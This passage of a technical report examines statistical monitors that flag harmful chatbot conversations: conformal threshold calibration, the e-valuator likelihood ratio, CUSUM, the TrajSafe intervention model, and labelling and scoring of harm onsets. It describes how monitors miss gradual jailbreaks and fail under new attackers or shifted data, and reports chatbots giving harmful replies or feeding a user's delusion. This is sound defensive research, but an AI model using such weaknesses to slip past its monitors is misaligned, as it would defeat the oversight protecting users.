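With 200 safe calibration conversations and a 5% target, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. Suppose a new safe conversation comes from the same source, and all 201 are ranked by their highest scores. The new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A threshold just above the tenth-highest calibration value flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/201, just under 5%. Allowing the threshold to flag a tenth calibration conversation would raise that probability to 11/201, which is over 5%.

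Strict targets require a lot of data. Even a threshold that flags nothing in the calibration set has k + 1 = 1, so a 0.1% target requires at least 999 safe conversations, none of them flagged. The most extreme score among the 999 then determines the threshold. With only 998, no threshold meets the target, so the monitor can never raise an alarm.

The method also requires an error measure that can't increase as the threshold rises. False alarms meet this condition because a higher threshold never flags more conversations, but the share of alarms that are wrong can increase. On the raw scores of A, B and C, one alarm in three is wrong at a threshold of 0.45, while at 0.55 the only remaining alarm is the false one in C. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the error can increase with the threshold, the procedure can miss its target by almost any amount.

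A developer who worries more about missed harm can calibrate on harmful conversations instead, choosing the highest threshold that misses few enough of them. With 99 harmful conversations and a 10% limit on misses, the threshold can miss at most nine. The developer can't also set the false-alarm rate, which then depends on how well the scorer separates harmful conversations from harmless ones.

### Guarantees on average and with high probability

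The conformal guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many developers each collected 200 safe conversations and used them to set a threshold, their true false-alarm rates would average no more than 5%. But about 45% of them would have a rate above 5%, and about 10% would have a rate above 7%.

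Angelopoulos and colleagues saw such variation in a test on medical images. They set a 10% limit on the share of diseased tissue a program would miss and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The program missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Some of that spread comes from the limited size of the test sets, but many splits must have exceeded 10%.

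A stronger guarantee says that the true rate stays below α for all but a small share δ of calibration sets. Sadhuka and colleagues use a binomial calculation for this. The threshold may flag at most m calibration conversations, where m is the largest number for which

Pr[Binomial(n, α) ≤ m] ≤ δ.

With n = 200, α = 5% and δ = 10%, m is five instead of nine. If the true rate were 5% or more, the probability of five or fewer flags would be at most about 6%.

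The stronger guarantee requires a higher threshold and a larger calibration set, and it lowers power. A 0.1% target with 90% confidence needs 2,302 safe conversations instead of 999. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues split the permitted error so that α and δ together stay within the target. With the same split, a 0.1% target would need more than 10,000 safe conversations. The stronger guarantee still seems the right choice for a chatbot with millions of users. The company will apply one threshold from one calibration set to everybody, so it helps little that other calibration sets would have given better thresholds.

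### The e-valuator

Both guarantees work with any statistic, including a single score, and leave open which one to use. Sadhuka and colleagues' e-valuator uses the whole history of scores. They designed it to stop AI agents that are heading for a wrong answer, but the method applies equally to conversations heading for harm. After turn t it computes the likelihood ratio

Mₜ = p_unsafe(s₁, …, sₜ) / p_safe(s₁, …, sₜ),

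which compares how probable the scores so far are in unsafe and in safe conversations. It starts at 1 and raises an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/α, or 20 for a 5% target.

A simplified version records only whether each score is at least 0.40. If each turn independently has a 40% chance of scoring that high in an unsafe conversation and a 10% chance in a safe one, a high score multiplies M by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a low score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. In a safe conversation, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so M does not rise on average.

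This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. For any scores, the average multiplier in a safe conversation is

Σ p_safe(s) · [p_unsafe(s)/p_safe(s)] = Σ p_unsafe(s) = 1,

where the sum runs over the possible next scores and each probability takes the earlier scores into account. M therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The average holding is still 1, and holdings can't be negative, so at most one gambler in 20 can get there. If more did, their winnings alone would push the average above 1. This result, known as Ville's inequality, covers all turns at once. The false-alarm rate stays within 5% whether the conversation lasts ten turns or 3,000, which neither a fixed per-turn rate nor CUSUM can offer.

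In conversation B, the simplified ratio falls to 0.13 during the five calm turns, then climbs to 34 at turn 9, where it raises an alarm. It raises no alarm in A, where it ends at 3.7, or in C, where it never exceeds 1. CUSUM caught B one turn earlier and also caught A, because it can't fall below zero, while the simplified ratio counts every calm turn as evidence of safety. If B had opened with 20 calm turns, the simplified ratio would have needed nine high scores to raise an alarm instead of four. The full e-valuator doesn't assume that turns are independent, so it could learn that harmful conversations often open calmly.

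Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio. For each turn number they train a simple classifier to predict from the scores so far whether the conversation is safe. If it gives a probability g, and a share q of the training conversations is safe, the estimate is

M̂ₜ = [(1 − g)/g] · [q/(1 − q)].

The second factor corrects for the proportion of safe to harmful conversations in the training data. A 90% probability of harm gives a ratio of 9 if half the training conversations were safe, and 81 if nine in ten were. Only the second ratio is high enough to trigger an alarm set at 20.

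The guarantee holds for the true ratio but can fail when the ratio is estimated. A version that relied on Ville's inequality exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate on several of Sadhuka and colleagues' six data sets. Their main version therefore sets the alarm level by applying the binomial calculation above to the highest estimated ratio in each safe calibration case. A poor estimate then reduces power but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

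The tests covered mathematics and question answering. On one set of questions, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, the e-valuator caught 78% of failures and a calibrated threshold on the raw scores caught 36%. However, the actual false-alarm rates were 31% for the e-valuator and 12% for the threshold, so the threshold was well below the permitted rate, possibly because some of the scores were probabilities that a language model had written out as text. If many cases share the same round number, a small change in the threshold can switch from flagging none of them to flagging all of them.

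### A single threshold against the e-valuator

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026) reports a more favourable result for the single threshold. It compares four monitors that received the same scores and calibration data. Two used a single threshold, one with the average guarantee and one with the high-probability guarantee. The other two were e-valuators, one with its alarm at 1/α and one with a calibrated alarm level.

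The test closest to this report's subject used conversations published in 2022 in which people tried to get a chatbot to misbehave. The labels were ratings of whether each attack succeeded. Llama Guard scored the conversation so far at every turn. All four monitors kept to their false-alarm targets. The e-valuator with the calibrated level had the highest power, but the single thresholds raised alarms earlier.

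According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a newsletter article about the study, the threshold with the average guarantee caught 32% of the harmful conversations and the e-valuator caught 54%. On average, the threshold's alarms came 26% of the way through the conversation and the e-valuator's came 55% of the way through. These averages cover only the conversations each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches just the early, obvious cases looks faster. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. If the e-valuator had caught the same 32% equally early, its other catches would have to come 97% of the way through on average. The threshold was probably also faster on many of the same conversations, because one bad score can trigger it, while the e-valuator's ratio usually has to build up.

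Power stayed below 80% for all the monitors, even at loose false-alarm targets. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to the Llama Guard scores, since that model had no special training for finding trouble partway through a conversation. On a second data set, FineHarm, they used a scorer trained for that kind of task, and power came close to 100%. The single thresholds did best on FineHarm. However, FineHarm contains single exchanges that the scorer checks word by word, so it doesn't test monitoring over many turns.

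An experiment on mathematics problems isolates the effect of the signal more cleanly. Schirmer and colleagues kept the monitors and problems the same but replaced a dedicated scorer with the solving model's own confidence in its words. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, power fell from over 90% to around 50% for all four monitors. This drop was larger than the differences they found between the monitors on these problems.

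A developer with a weak scorer should therefore probably improve the scorer before building a more complex monitor. The red-team result gives some support to more complex monitors, because a 22-point gain in power is substantial and could justify a later alarm when harm builds slowly. But a new monitor's design deserves credit only if the monitor beats a calibrated threshold on the same scores at the same false-alarm rate.

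The false-alarm targets in the study are also far above what a large service could use. The newsletter's figures appear to be based on a 20% false-alarm rate. At that rate, if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the e-valuator would produce 54 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones per 100,000 conversations. The lowest target that Schirmer and colleagues list is 5%, and the monitors might rank differently at 0.1%.

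### When the guarantees fail

All these guarantees assume that new conversations come from the same source as the calibration set. A false-alarm guarantee concerns only safe conversations, so new kinds of safe user can break it. For example, a chatbot that becomes popular with crime writers will have more conversations like C. A new version of the chatbot can also break the guarantee, since different replies can get different scores even if the users haven't changed.

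New attackers don't raise the false-alarm rate, but they may cause the monitor to miss more attacks, which a false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover. If the developer has calibrated the threshold on harmful conversations to limit misses, a new kind of attack can break that guarantee. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a test of whether a stream of attack prompts comes from any known source. The test's power depends on how far the new source is from the most similar known one, so it would be slow to detect an attacker whose prompts closely resemble familiar ones.

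Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, used conformal risk control to set thresholds on one data set and applied them to another, in tasks such as extracting names from text. The method missed its target in 14 of 16 transfers. These were hard cases because the models' ordinary error rates were already above the target, and none involved conversations. Adjusting the threshold after each result helped when the data changed gradually, but not in these transfers.

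The false-alarm rate is easy to track. Because harm is rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the overall alarm rate is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. If a monitor with a 1% target starts flagging 3% of conversations, a developer can tell that something has changed before anyone reviews a transcript. Developers can't detect a rise in missed harm this way.

A guarantee can also hold overall but fail for a particular group. Suppose 5% of users are novelists, and the monitor flags 60% of their conversations but only 2.1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still the promised 5%. People who have long conversations may similarly get more than their share of alarms. A separate calibration set for each group would help, if the developer can identify the groups and collect enough conversations from them.

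If annotators mistakenly mark the most suspicious-looking safe conversations as harmful, those conversations drop out of the calibration set and the threshold ends up too low. Marking a harmful conversation as safe raises the threshold. With a 0.1% target and 999 conversations, one such mistake can determine the threshold, and a random sample of that size would contain about one harmful conversation.

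### Different thresholds for different responses

A monitor doesn't have to choose between silence and shutting a conversation down. It can send the conversation to a reviewer, change the chatbot's next reply or end the exchange, with a separate threshold for each. The more a false alarm costs the user, the stricter the threshold should be. With 999 safe calibration conversations and one harmful conversation in 1,000, a developer might choose these targets:

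| Response | False-alarm target | Most calibration conversations flagged | False alarms per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 5% | 49 | 4,995 |
| Changed reply | 1% | 9 | 999 |
| Stop | 0.1% | 0 | 100 |

Suppose the CUSUM thresholds for the three example conversations are 0.3 for review, 0.5 for a changed reply and 1.0 for stopping. Conversation C goes to a reviewer at turn 5 without the novelist noticing. A goes to review at turn 8 and gets a changed reply at turn 9. B goes to review at turn 7, gets a changed reply at turn 8 and is stopped at turn 10. The first response can also be automatic, as when Yan and colleagues simulate possible futures for conversations in the grey zone below their alarm level.

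Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, trained a small language model, TrajSafe, to choose how a chatbot's replies should change. Before each reply, TrajSafe either does nothing or gives the chatbot one of five kinds of instruction: engage normally with some added caution, ask what the user is trying to do, limit the content of the reply, steer towards a safer goal, or refuse.

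TrajSafe has no explicit threshold. Its training reward sets the balance instead, giving equal weight to the harmlessness of the conversation and to restraint:

R = 0.5(1 − h) + 0.5s.

Here h is a harm score for the whole conversation, from 0 to 1. In a benign conversation, s is 1 if TrajSafe never intervenes and at most 0.3 if it does. In a malicious one, s is 0 if TrajSafe never intervenes, 1 if it intervenes once or twice, and 0.3 lower for each further intervention. One needless intervention in a five-turn benign conversation reduces s to 0.24, which lowers the reward by 0.38. In effect, the developers set the penalty for a false alarm in advance, and the model learns when an intervention is worth risking it.

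Guo and colleagues tested TrajSafe on 132 malicious and 146 benign scenarios with simulated users. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the chatbot:

| Monitor | Malicious: harmful reply | Benign: needless refusal | Benign: turns with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 8.9% | – |
| GPT-oss-safeguard, user messages only | 29.6% | 55.5% | 23.2% |
| Untrained monitor with the same role | 54.6% | 34.3% | 94.3% |
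| TrajSafe | 9.9% | 11.6% | 5.4% |

The untrained monitor intervened on almost every turn and still allowed far more harm than TrajSafe, so how a monitor intervenes evidently matters as well as how often. In malicious conversations, TrajSafe mostly steered towards safer goals or asked about the user's intentions. With TrajSafe, only four more conversations out of 146 had needless refusals.

Some of TrajSafe's advantage comes from having trained on other scenarios from the same collection as the test. On scenarios from an independent source, TrajSafe reduced harmful replies from 73.1% to 15.4%, while GPT-oss-safeguard reduced them to 32.7%. Better detection and better instructions could each explain part of this difference, because the chatbot received a standard warning when GPT-oss-safeguard flagged a message, whereas TrajSafe wrote an instruction for the situation. The users were also simulated,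 and real attackers may be better at lying convincingly when asked about their intentions.

TrajSafe intervened on about 40% of turns in malicious conversations and 5.4% in benign ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were malicious and all conversations were the same length, fewer than 1% of its interventions would fall in malicious conversations. The true share may be higher, because the benign test scenarios deliberately sound sensitive and ordinary conversations should trigger fewer interventions. But because malicious conversations are rare, most people who see an intervention will have done nothing wrong, which is a good reason to ask a question or answer more carefully rather than refuse.

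Human review also takes staff time. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 125 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression used a chatbot for two weeks. The team set a classifier to be highly sensitive to signs of self-harm or of harm to the user by others, and a clinician reviewed every flagged transcript within two hours.

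Ten participants (8%) triggered an alert, one each, and none needed a safety-check phone call. The five alerts about self-harm concerned things like panic attacks, fears about the death of a loved one and feeling like a burden. Participants exchanged a median of 157 messages and replies with the chatbot. If that is typical, the classifier raised an alert at only about one turn in 2,000 but still flagged one person in 12.

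For a service with a million similar users, the same rate would mean about 5,700 reviews a day. We can't tell from the pilot how many of those would be worthwhile. None of the ten alerts was an urgent case, but statistically the true share of urgent cases among alerts could still be as high as about a quarter. Graupensperger and colleagues had also excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts or serious mental illness, so urgent cases should have been rare. They report reviews only of flagged transcripts, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

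An alert that doesn't justify a phone call may still justify a response from the chatbot. If a user mentions feeling like a burden, which is a known risk factor for suicide, the chatbot could ask a gentle follow-up question or mention a helpline. The service could set a lower threshold for these responses and keep a stricter one for alerts that require a clinician within two hours.

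## Labelling turns, onsets and whole conversations

Setting a threshold requires conversations already labelled safe or harmful. Training a scorer may also require a label for every turn, and measuring detection delay requires a label marking the turn where the trouble began. These labels can come from people, language models or the program that generated the conversations.

### Three kinds of label

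A conversation label records whether the whole exchange is harmful, a turn label records whether a single turn is harmful, and an onset label records the turn where the harmful pattern began. The three labels agree in conversation B, where the scores jump at turn 6. The conversation is harmful, as are turns 6 to 10, and the onset is turn 6.

Turn labels and whole-conversation labels don't always agree. When a user splits a forbidden procedure into innocent questions, an annotator could reasonably label every turn safe even though the conversation is harmful. In conversation D, the chatbot goes along with a man's belief that his neighbours are poisoning his water, then recovers by helping him check it. Several turns deserve a harmful label, but annotators could disagree about the whole conversation, depending on how much weight they give the recovery.

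Onsets are the hardest to label because one misjudged turn can move the onset by several turns, though it often leaves the conversation label unchanged. For example, the annotators of the political podcasts disagreed about most of the change points they marked.

### Hindsight and gradual change

The user in B mentions at turn 3 that he keeps three dating profiles under different names. An annotator who has read only that far might think he is testing which profile gets more replies. After he asks at turn 6 how to tell whether a match has savings, the same remark looks like preparation for fraud. An annotator who has read the whole conversation may therefore put the onset at turn 3.

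That isn't necessarily a mistake. If he created the profiles for fraud, the plan had begun by turn 3, and someone studying how such frauds develop would want that answer. Someone testing a live monitor needs the first turn at which a careful reader of the conversation so far could have recognised the problem. With an onset at turn 3, the CUSUM alarm at turn 8 counts as five turns late instead of two, and the extra three turns are due to information that the monitor didn't have.

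Gradual change causes a separate problem, which remains even if the annotator doesn't know the ending. These are some reasonable rules for choosing an onset in conversation A, where the scores climb steadily, and in B:

| Onset rule | Onset in A | Onset in B | Delay of the turn 9 alarm in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score above the opening score | 2 | 3 | 7 turns |
| First score at least double the opening score | 4 | 6 | 5 turns |
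| First score above 0.25 | 5 | 6 | 4 turns |
| First turn after the best single cut | 6 | 6 | 3 turns |
| First score of at least 0.45 | 9 | 6 | 0 turns |

Four of the five rules agree on B, but all five disagree on A. The same alarm in A can be seven turns late or exactly on time, depending on the rule. An average delay for drifting conversations therefore depends heavily on what the annotators meant by an onset.

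Hu and colleagues trained their jailbreak detector on conversations with both gradual and sudden onsets. In 4,986 conversations, the user starts on a harmless topic and steers towards a harmful request over 6 to 34 messages, which the researchers say makes the transition point difficult to identify. In another 903, a single adversarial message appears late in an otherwise harmless conversation, so the onset is unambiguous.

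### Moments of change

One option is to label sudden and gradual changes separately, as *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) does for posts by 500 people on TalkLife, a peer-support network for mental health. A *Switch* is a sudden shift in mood from positive to negative, or the reverse. An *Escalation* is a gradual change in which a neutral or negative mood becomes more negative, or a neutral or positive mood becomes more positive.

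Three annotators could see each person's complete timeline, which usually covered about two weeks, as well as the dates, other users' comments and the emotion the person had chosen for each post. They marked the first post of a Switch and the peak of an Escalation, meaning its most positive or negative post, and then the range of posts that belonged to each change. The peak of an Escalation is probably easier to identify than its start, but hindsight could still have influenced the labels because the annotators could read to the end of the timeline.

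CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, used the same two categories in a 2022 competition. In their call for participants, the organisers asked teams to find periods of changed mood rather than single points. A second task was to rate each person's suicide risk, and the organisers encouraged participants to explore whether mood changes helped with that rating (Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues, 2022, *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task*).

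The original annotators agreed as follows. Each percentage is a share of the posts that got the label from at least one annotator.

| Label | All three agreed | At least two agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 69% | 89% |
| Escalation | 19% | 50% |
| Switch | 8% | 30% |

Tsakalidis and colleagues chose this measure because standard agreement statistics, such as kappa, subtract the agreement expected by chance and tend to be low when a label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 5% of posts and give the same verdict on 95% of all posts. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.47. By the measure in the table, their agreement on marked posts would be 33%.

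The agreement figures for Switches are low but well above chance. They imply that the average annotator placed about 7% of posts in a Switch. If three people had each marked 7% of posts at random, all three would have agreed on about 0.2% of the posts marked by at least one of them, and at least two would have agreed on about 7%.

The agreement measure compares whole ranges, which favours long changes. If two annotators mark two-post ranges that are one post apart, they share one post out of three, while with eight-post ranges they share seven out of nine. The agreement figures therefore don't show that sudden changes are harder to date than gradual ones, or how often annotators chose the same first post.

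Some of the disagreement was about whether a change had happened at all. The only native English speaker marked almost twice as many Switches as either of the other two annotators, often in very subtle cases. The final labels required two votes, so they left out 70% of the posts that at least one annotator had placed in a Switch. Some of those were probably errors, but others may have been changes that only the native speaker noticed. The annotators also spent only about five minutes on each timeline, or eight seconds per post.

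The scheme's main advantage for chatbot conversations is that it would give A and B different kinds of label. A would have an Escalation that peaks at turn 10, and B would have a Switch that starts at turn 6. The scheme would need some changes, though. Neither definition covers a gradual recovery like D's, and a Switch can be a single post, so the novelist's grim question in C might count as one. Annotators would also have to record whether the user or the chatbot changed.

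### What clinicians agreed on in SIM-VAIL

A language-model judge scored the turns in the SIM-VAIL mental-health audit. To check its scores, Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 doctors in Britain and the United States. The doctors rated the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful) without knowing which chatbot had replied or what score the judge had given. They gave 488 ratings across 375 exchanges, each made up of a simulated user message and the chatbot's reply.

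A clinician's rating had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with another clinician's. The intraclass correlation for the clinicians, roughly the share of variation in their ratings that comes from real differences between the exchanges, was 0.31. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge's turn scores were at least as reliable as an independent clinician's.

Suppose each clinician's rating combines a view that all clinicians share with an independent error. A correlation of 0.41 between clinicians then means that each one's ratings correlate at √0.41 ≈ 0.64 with the shared view. Even a judge that reproduced the shared view perfectly would correlate at only 0.64 with a single clinician. Under this assumption, the judge's actual correlation of 0.49 with a single clinician implies a correlation of 0.49/0.64 ≈ 0.77 with the shared view, higher than a typical clinician's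 0.64.

Clinicians and the judge can agree and both be wrong. If both tend to rate warm replies as safe, they will agree even when the warmth is feeding a delusion. Noise in the clinicians' ratings makes this harder to detect, because when a clinician and the judge disagree, either could be mistaken. Outperforming one noisy clinician is therefore a much weaker result than being accurate.

Several details of the study also limit what the comparison can show:

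- Only 104 exchanges had ratings from two or more clinicians. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.56 for the correlation between clinicians. The judge's 0.49 falls within it, so the judge may not really have outperformed them.
- The analysis subtracted each clinician's average rating before computing the correlations. This removes differences in strictness, but it also means that the correlations can't show whether the judge's 7 corresponds to a clinician's 7.
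- The sample included similar numbers of exchanges at each of the judge's ten score levels, and a wide spread of scores raises correlations. If the judge's scores were half as spread out, the usual correction would reduce 0.49 to about 0.27.
- Of the ten clinicians who reported a specialty, none was a psychiatrist.

Agreement was better for whole conversations. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, scored 270 of them, and his scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.73 with the judge's. This fits the idea that conversations are easier to label than turns, but he had helped write the simulated users' profiles, so he wasn't an independent rater. The judge's conversation scores also barely changed when the team reworded the scoring definitions (an intraclass correlation of 0.96), which is evidence that the judge is consistent but doesn't show that it is accurate.

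### Noise and the location of a change

Scoring errors can make it hard to say where a change occurred, even if they average out over a whole conversation. Suppose the true scores jump from one level to another, and the measured scores include independent, normally distributed noise. An analyst who knew both levels and had many turns on each side of the jump would find the exact turn 28% of the time if the jump equalled one standard deviation of the noise, 64% if it equalled two, and 86% if it equalled three. An analyst who must estimate the levels from ten turns will usually do worse.

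Suppose one clinician rates every turn and the ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points. With a correlation of 0.41 between clinicians, the noise has a standard deviation of about 3 × √0.59 ≈ 2.3 points. A jump from 3 to 7.6 is then only twice the noise, so even the well-informed analyst would miss the exact turn more than a third of the time. Averaging four clinicians' ratings would halve the noise, and the analyst would find the exact turn about 95% of the time, provided the clinicians' errors are independent.

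Noise can also make the risk level appear to change when it hasn't. If the true level is 5 throughout and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, each turn has about a 9% chance of reaching 7, the score that marks an inflection point in SIM-VAIL. Over eight turns, more than half of such conversations would show a false inflection point.

The same noise is much less of a problem for the finding that average scores rose over the 810 conversations, because independent errors largely cancel in an average. Averaging would not remove a systematic error, such as the judge treating a user's distress as evidence of a bad reply.

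### TRACE's scale

*TRACE*, a defence that trains a chatbot to assess the conversation before each reply, builds the effect of earlier turns into its labels. The scores run from 1 to 5:

1. The conversation is benign.
2. The topic is sensitive, but the request is credibly benign.
3. The conversation is heading towards harm, but a helpful answer to the current message would not itself be harmful.
4. The request is disguised, and a helpful answer would have to include harmful content.
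5. The harmful intent is plain.

A conversation gets at least a 3 if the turns together reveal a harmful direction beyond what any single turn would suggest. It moves from 3 to 4 if a natural, helpful answer to the current message would have to include harmful content. In B, the question about savings might get a 2 on its own, but with the three profiles it probably deserves a 3. If the user then asked for a message to persuade a match to send money, the score would be 4.

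Unlike a general instruction to consider the context, the tests require an annotator to say what the earlier turns add. The scale is less useful for gradual harm to vulnerable users. The man in D isn't trying to manipulate the chatbot, so his conversation might score 2 throughout, however much the chatbot encourages his belief.

To make the training labels, the developers turned each conversation into a series of prefixes, each ending with a user message that the chatbot had not yet answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each prefix after writing out an innocent and a hostile interpretation. It had no access to later turns, so they couldn't influence the score.

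Two graduate students then scored 200 prefixes. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.90. Agreement with Claude was 0.86 for one student and 0.84 for the other.

These figures are much higher than SIM-VAIL's, but the tasks were different. The students were trained and could see the conversation so far, and the sample contained 125 prefixes from attacks and 75 from benign conversations, many of which were probably easy to tell apart. Weighted kappa also gives only a small penalty for near misses. If scores are evenly spread from 1 to 5 and two annotators differ by one point on 30% of prefixes, it is still about 0.92. Yet a one-point difference between 2 and 3 can change which turn is labelled as the onset. *TRACE* doesn't report how often the annotators agreed on the first turn to reach 3, which would be more relevant for dating a change.

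### Copying the conversation's label

Turn labels are expensive, so some developers label only the conversation and copy that label onto every turn. Mishra and colleagues train their detector this way. To reduce the influence of the early turns, they give turn t of n a weight of

wₜ = (t/n)^ρ,

where ρ is normally 1. In B, the weights rise from 0.1 to 1, but the five calm turns still carry 27% of the total. Without the weights they would carry 50%, and with ρ = 2 they would carry 14%.

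Copied labels are suitable for training a forecast. If harmful and harmless conversations are equally common in the training data and open in the same way, the best output after the first turn is 0.5, the probability that a conversation with that opening is harmful. Treating that output as a measure of the harm in the first turn would make the calm opening of B look suspicious.

A worse problem arises when harmful and harmless conversations open differently for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, if the conversations were written from templates, the harmful ones might use slightly different greetings. A detector can learn these greetings and appear to give very early warnings. Testing it on conversations from another source could expose this.

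Another approach, multiple-instance learning, requires only that the highest turn score match the conversation's label, so the model must learn which turn is responsible. This suits a single dangerous reply better than a harmful procedure spread over many innocent questions. Hu and colleagues included an output for this purpose in their detector but gave it no weight in training, so the model learned from conversation labels alone. They also kept only the last 24 messages of longer conversations. If the harmful reply came earlier, the model was trained on a "harmful" label without the text that justified it.

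Onset labels can also come directly from the program that generates the conversations. Mishra and colleagues' data set records the turn at which each harmful pattern begins. This takes little effort and avoids disagreement between annotators, but the label marks where the pattern starts in the program's plan, and a reader might not notice the pattern until several turns later.

### Labels from a vote of classifiers

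Another shortcut is to use existing classifiers to label harmful replies, as in SafeDream's tests, where two of three had to agree. A vote can correct one classifier's mistakes, but not those that several share. A monitor that also makes those shared mistakes is then scored as correct.

Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful replies, and the vote flags 80 of them along with ten harmless ones. A perfect monitor flags exactly the 100 harmful replies. Scored against the vote, it catches only 80 of the 90 replies labelled harmful (89%) and appears to raise 20 false alarms. A monitor that copies the vote gets a perfect score, although it misses 20 harmful replies.

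Some classifier labels may contain hardly any information. Mishra and colleagues used keyword-based refusal labels that rarely matched Llama Guard 3's (kappa was 0.00, which means agreement was no better than chance). With two possible labels, agreement that low can equal chance only if at least one of the methods gave the same label to more than nine in ten turns.

Classifier labels are still useful for large training sets, where human labelling would be impractical. For a test set, people should check a random sample that includes replies every classifier passed, because checking only flagged replies would miss any harm that no classifier caught.

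### Better ways to label an onset

Annotating prefixes is the most direct protection against hindsight. An annotator can read one turn at a time and commit to a score before the next turn appears, so they only need to read the conversation once. To measure the effect of hindsight, a second group could label the same conversations with the endings visible. Prefix annotators can still be biased by what they know about the sample. If they know that most of the conversations are attacks, they will probably become suspicious too early.

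A gradual change has no single starting point, even with prefix annotation, so an interval works better. An annotator might say that the change in A began somewhere between turns 2 and 6, which makes the alarm at turn 9 between three and seven turns late. In B, without hindsight, the interval would be turn 6 alone. A wide interval suggests drift or an unclear case, but it also makes it harder to compare monitors whose alarms are only a turn or two apart. The tolerance windows used in scoring involve a similar trade-off.

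Having several annotators shows how much a label depends on who made it. For onsets, a majority vote is often a poor way to combine their answers. If three annotators choose turns 2, 5 and 6 for A, no turn has a majority, and treating that as "no change" would remove slow harm from the data. Publishing all three answers and measuring the delay from each is better. Annotators should also say separately whether a change happened and when, so that disagreement about harm doesn't get mixed up with disagreement about timing. More annotators won't correct an error they all make, including hindsight bias if they all know the ending.

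These methods solve different problems, so a careful study would combine them. For example, three annotators could read each conversation turn by turn, without seeing how it ends, and each record an interval from the turn when they first become suspicious to the turn when they become confident.

Labelling costs are manageable if developers collect detailed labels only where they need them. SIM-VAIL paid clinicians $65 for a session of about 16 exchanges, or roughly $4 per rating. At that rate, having three clinicians rate every turn of 999 safe ten-turn conversations would cost about $120,000. Calibrating a false-alarm threshold requires only conversation-level labels. Developers could instead spend the money on labelling onsets in the test set's harmful conversations, since they need those labels to measure detection delay.

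## Testing whether a monitor works

A developer can test a monitor by running it on labeled conversations and counting its mistakes. The result depends heavily on which measure and which test conversations the developer chooses. A monitor can do well on one measure and be nearly useless by another, and it can get a near-perfect score by detecting something unrelated to harm.

### Measures and the questions they answer

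| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do harmful conversations tend to score higher than harmless ones? | AUC, the area under the ROC curve |
| How much harm does the monitor catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms? | Power at a fixed false-alarm rate |
| Does the alarm come in time? | Lead or detection delay |
| Does the monitor find the turn where the change happened? | Precision and recall within a tolerance window |

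The ROC curve plots power against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Computing the area under it (AUC) requires one number per conversation, usually the highest value that the monitor's statistic reaches. For conversations A, B and C, using the highest single-turn score gives an AUC of 0, because the novelist's conversation C ranks above both unsafe ones. CUSUM ranks both unsafe conversations above C, so its AUC is 1.

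The AUC averages a monitor's power over every false-alarm rate, including rates that no service would accept. Suppose one monitor ranks half the harmful conversations above every harmless one, and scores the other half no differently from harmless ones. Its AUC is 0.75, and its power at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is 50%. Suppose a second monitor has the same AUC, but its scores for harmful and harmless conversations follow two overlapping normal distributions of equal width. Its power at that false-alarm rate is under 2%. A developer choosing between them needs to know their power at a false-alarm rate the service would accept.

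A tolerance window counts a detected change as correct if it falls within a set number of turns of the labelled change. The political-podcast study allowed one segment either way. In a ten-turn conversation, a change can begin at any of nine turns, so if the labelled change is at turn 6, a window of one turn either side accepts a third of random guesses, and a window of two turns accepts five-ninths. A program that reported changes at turns 3, 6 and 9 of every such conversation would find every labelled change within one turn, so recall should be reported with precision. Such figures would be easier to judge if studies gave results for several window widths, with the score of a random guess at each.

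### Delay and the cases a monitor misses

The average delays for the single threshold and the e-valuator cover only the conversations each monitor caught. Averages like these can make a monitor look faster because it misses the hard conversations. Suppose a test has 100 harmful conversations. Monitor X catches 40 easy ones, each one turn after the onset. Monitor Y catches the same 40 just as quickly and another 40 four turns after the onset. X's average delay is 1 turn and Y's is 2.5, even though X misses 40 conversations that Y catches.

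A better measure is the share of all harmful conversations caught within a given number of turns. Within one turn, X and Y both catch 40%. Within four turns, X still catches 40%, while Y catches 80%. Another option is the median delay, with every miss counted as infinite. Y's median is four turns, and X has no finite median because it misses more than half of the conversations.

An alarm's lead time also depends on the event it is measured against. Mishra and colleagues report that their main detector raised its alarm an average of 1.83 turns early, but they define this figure in one place as turns left before the onset of harm and elsewhere as turns left before the conversation ends. In an eight-turn conversation where the harm begins at turn 5, an alarm at turn 6 comes two turns before the end but one turn after the harm begins.

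### The early-risk-detection error

A single measure can combine misses, false alarms and delay. The best-known one is the early-risk-detection error (ERDE), which David Losada and Fabio Crestani proposed in 2016. It became a standard measure in eRisk, a series of research competitions in which programs read people's online posts in order and look for signs of conditions such as depression. Each case has a cost:

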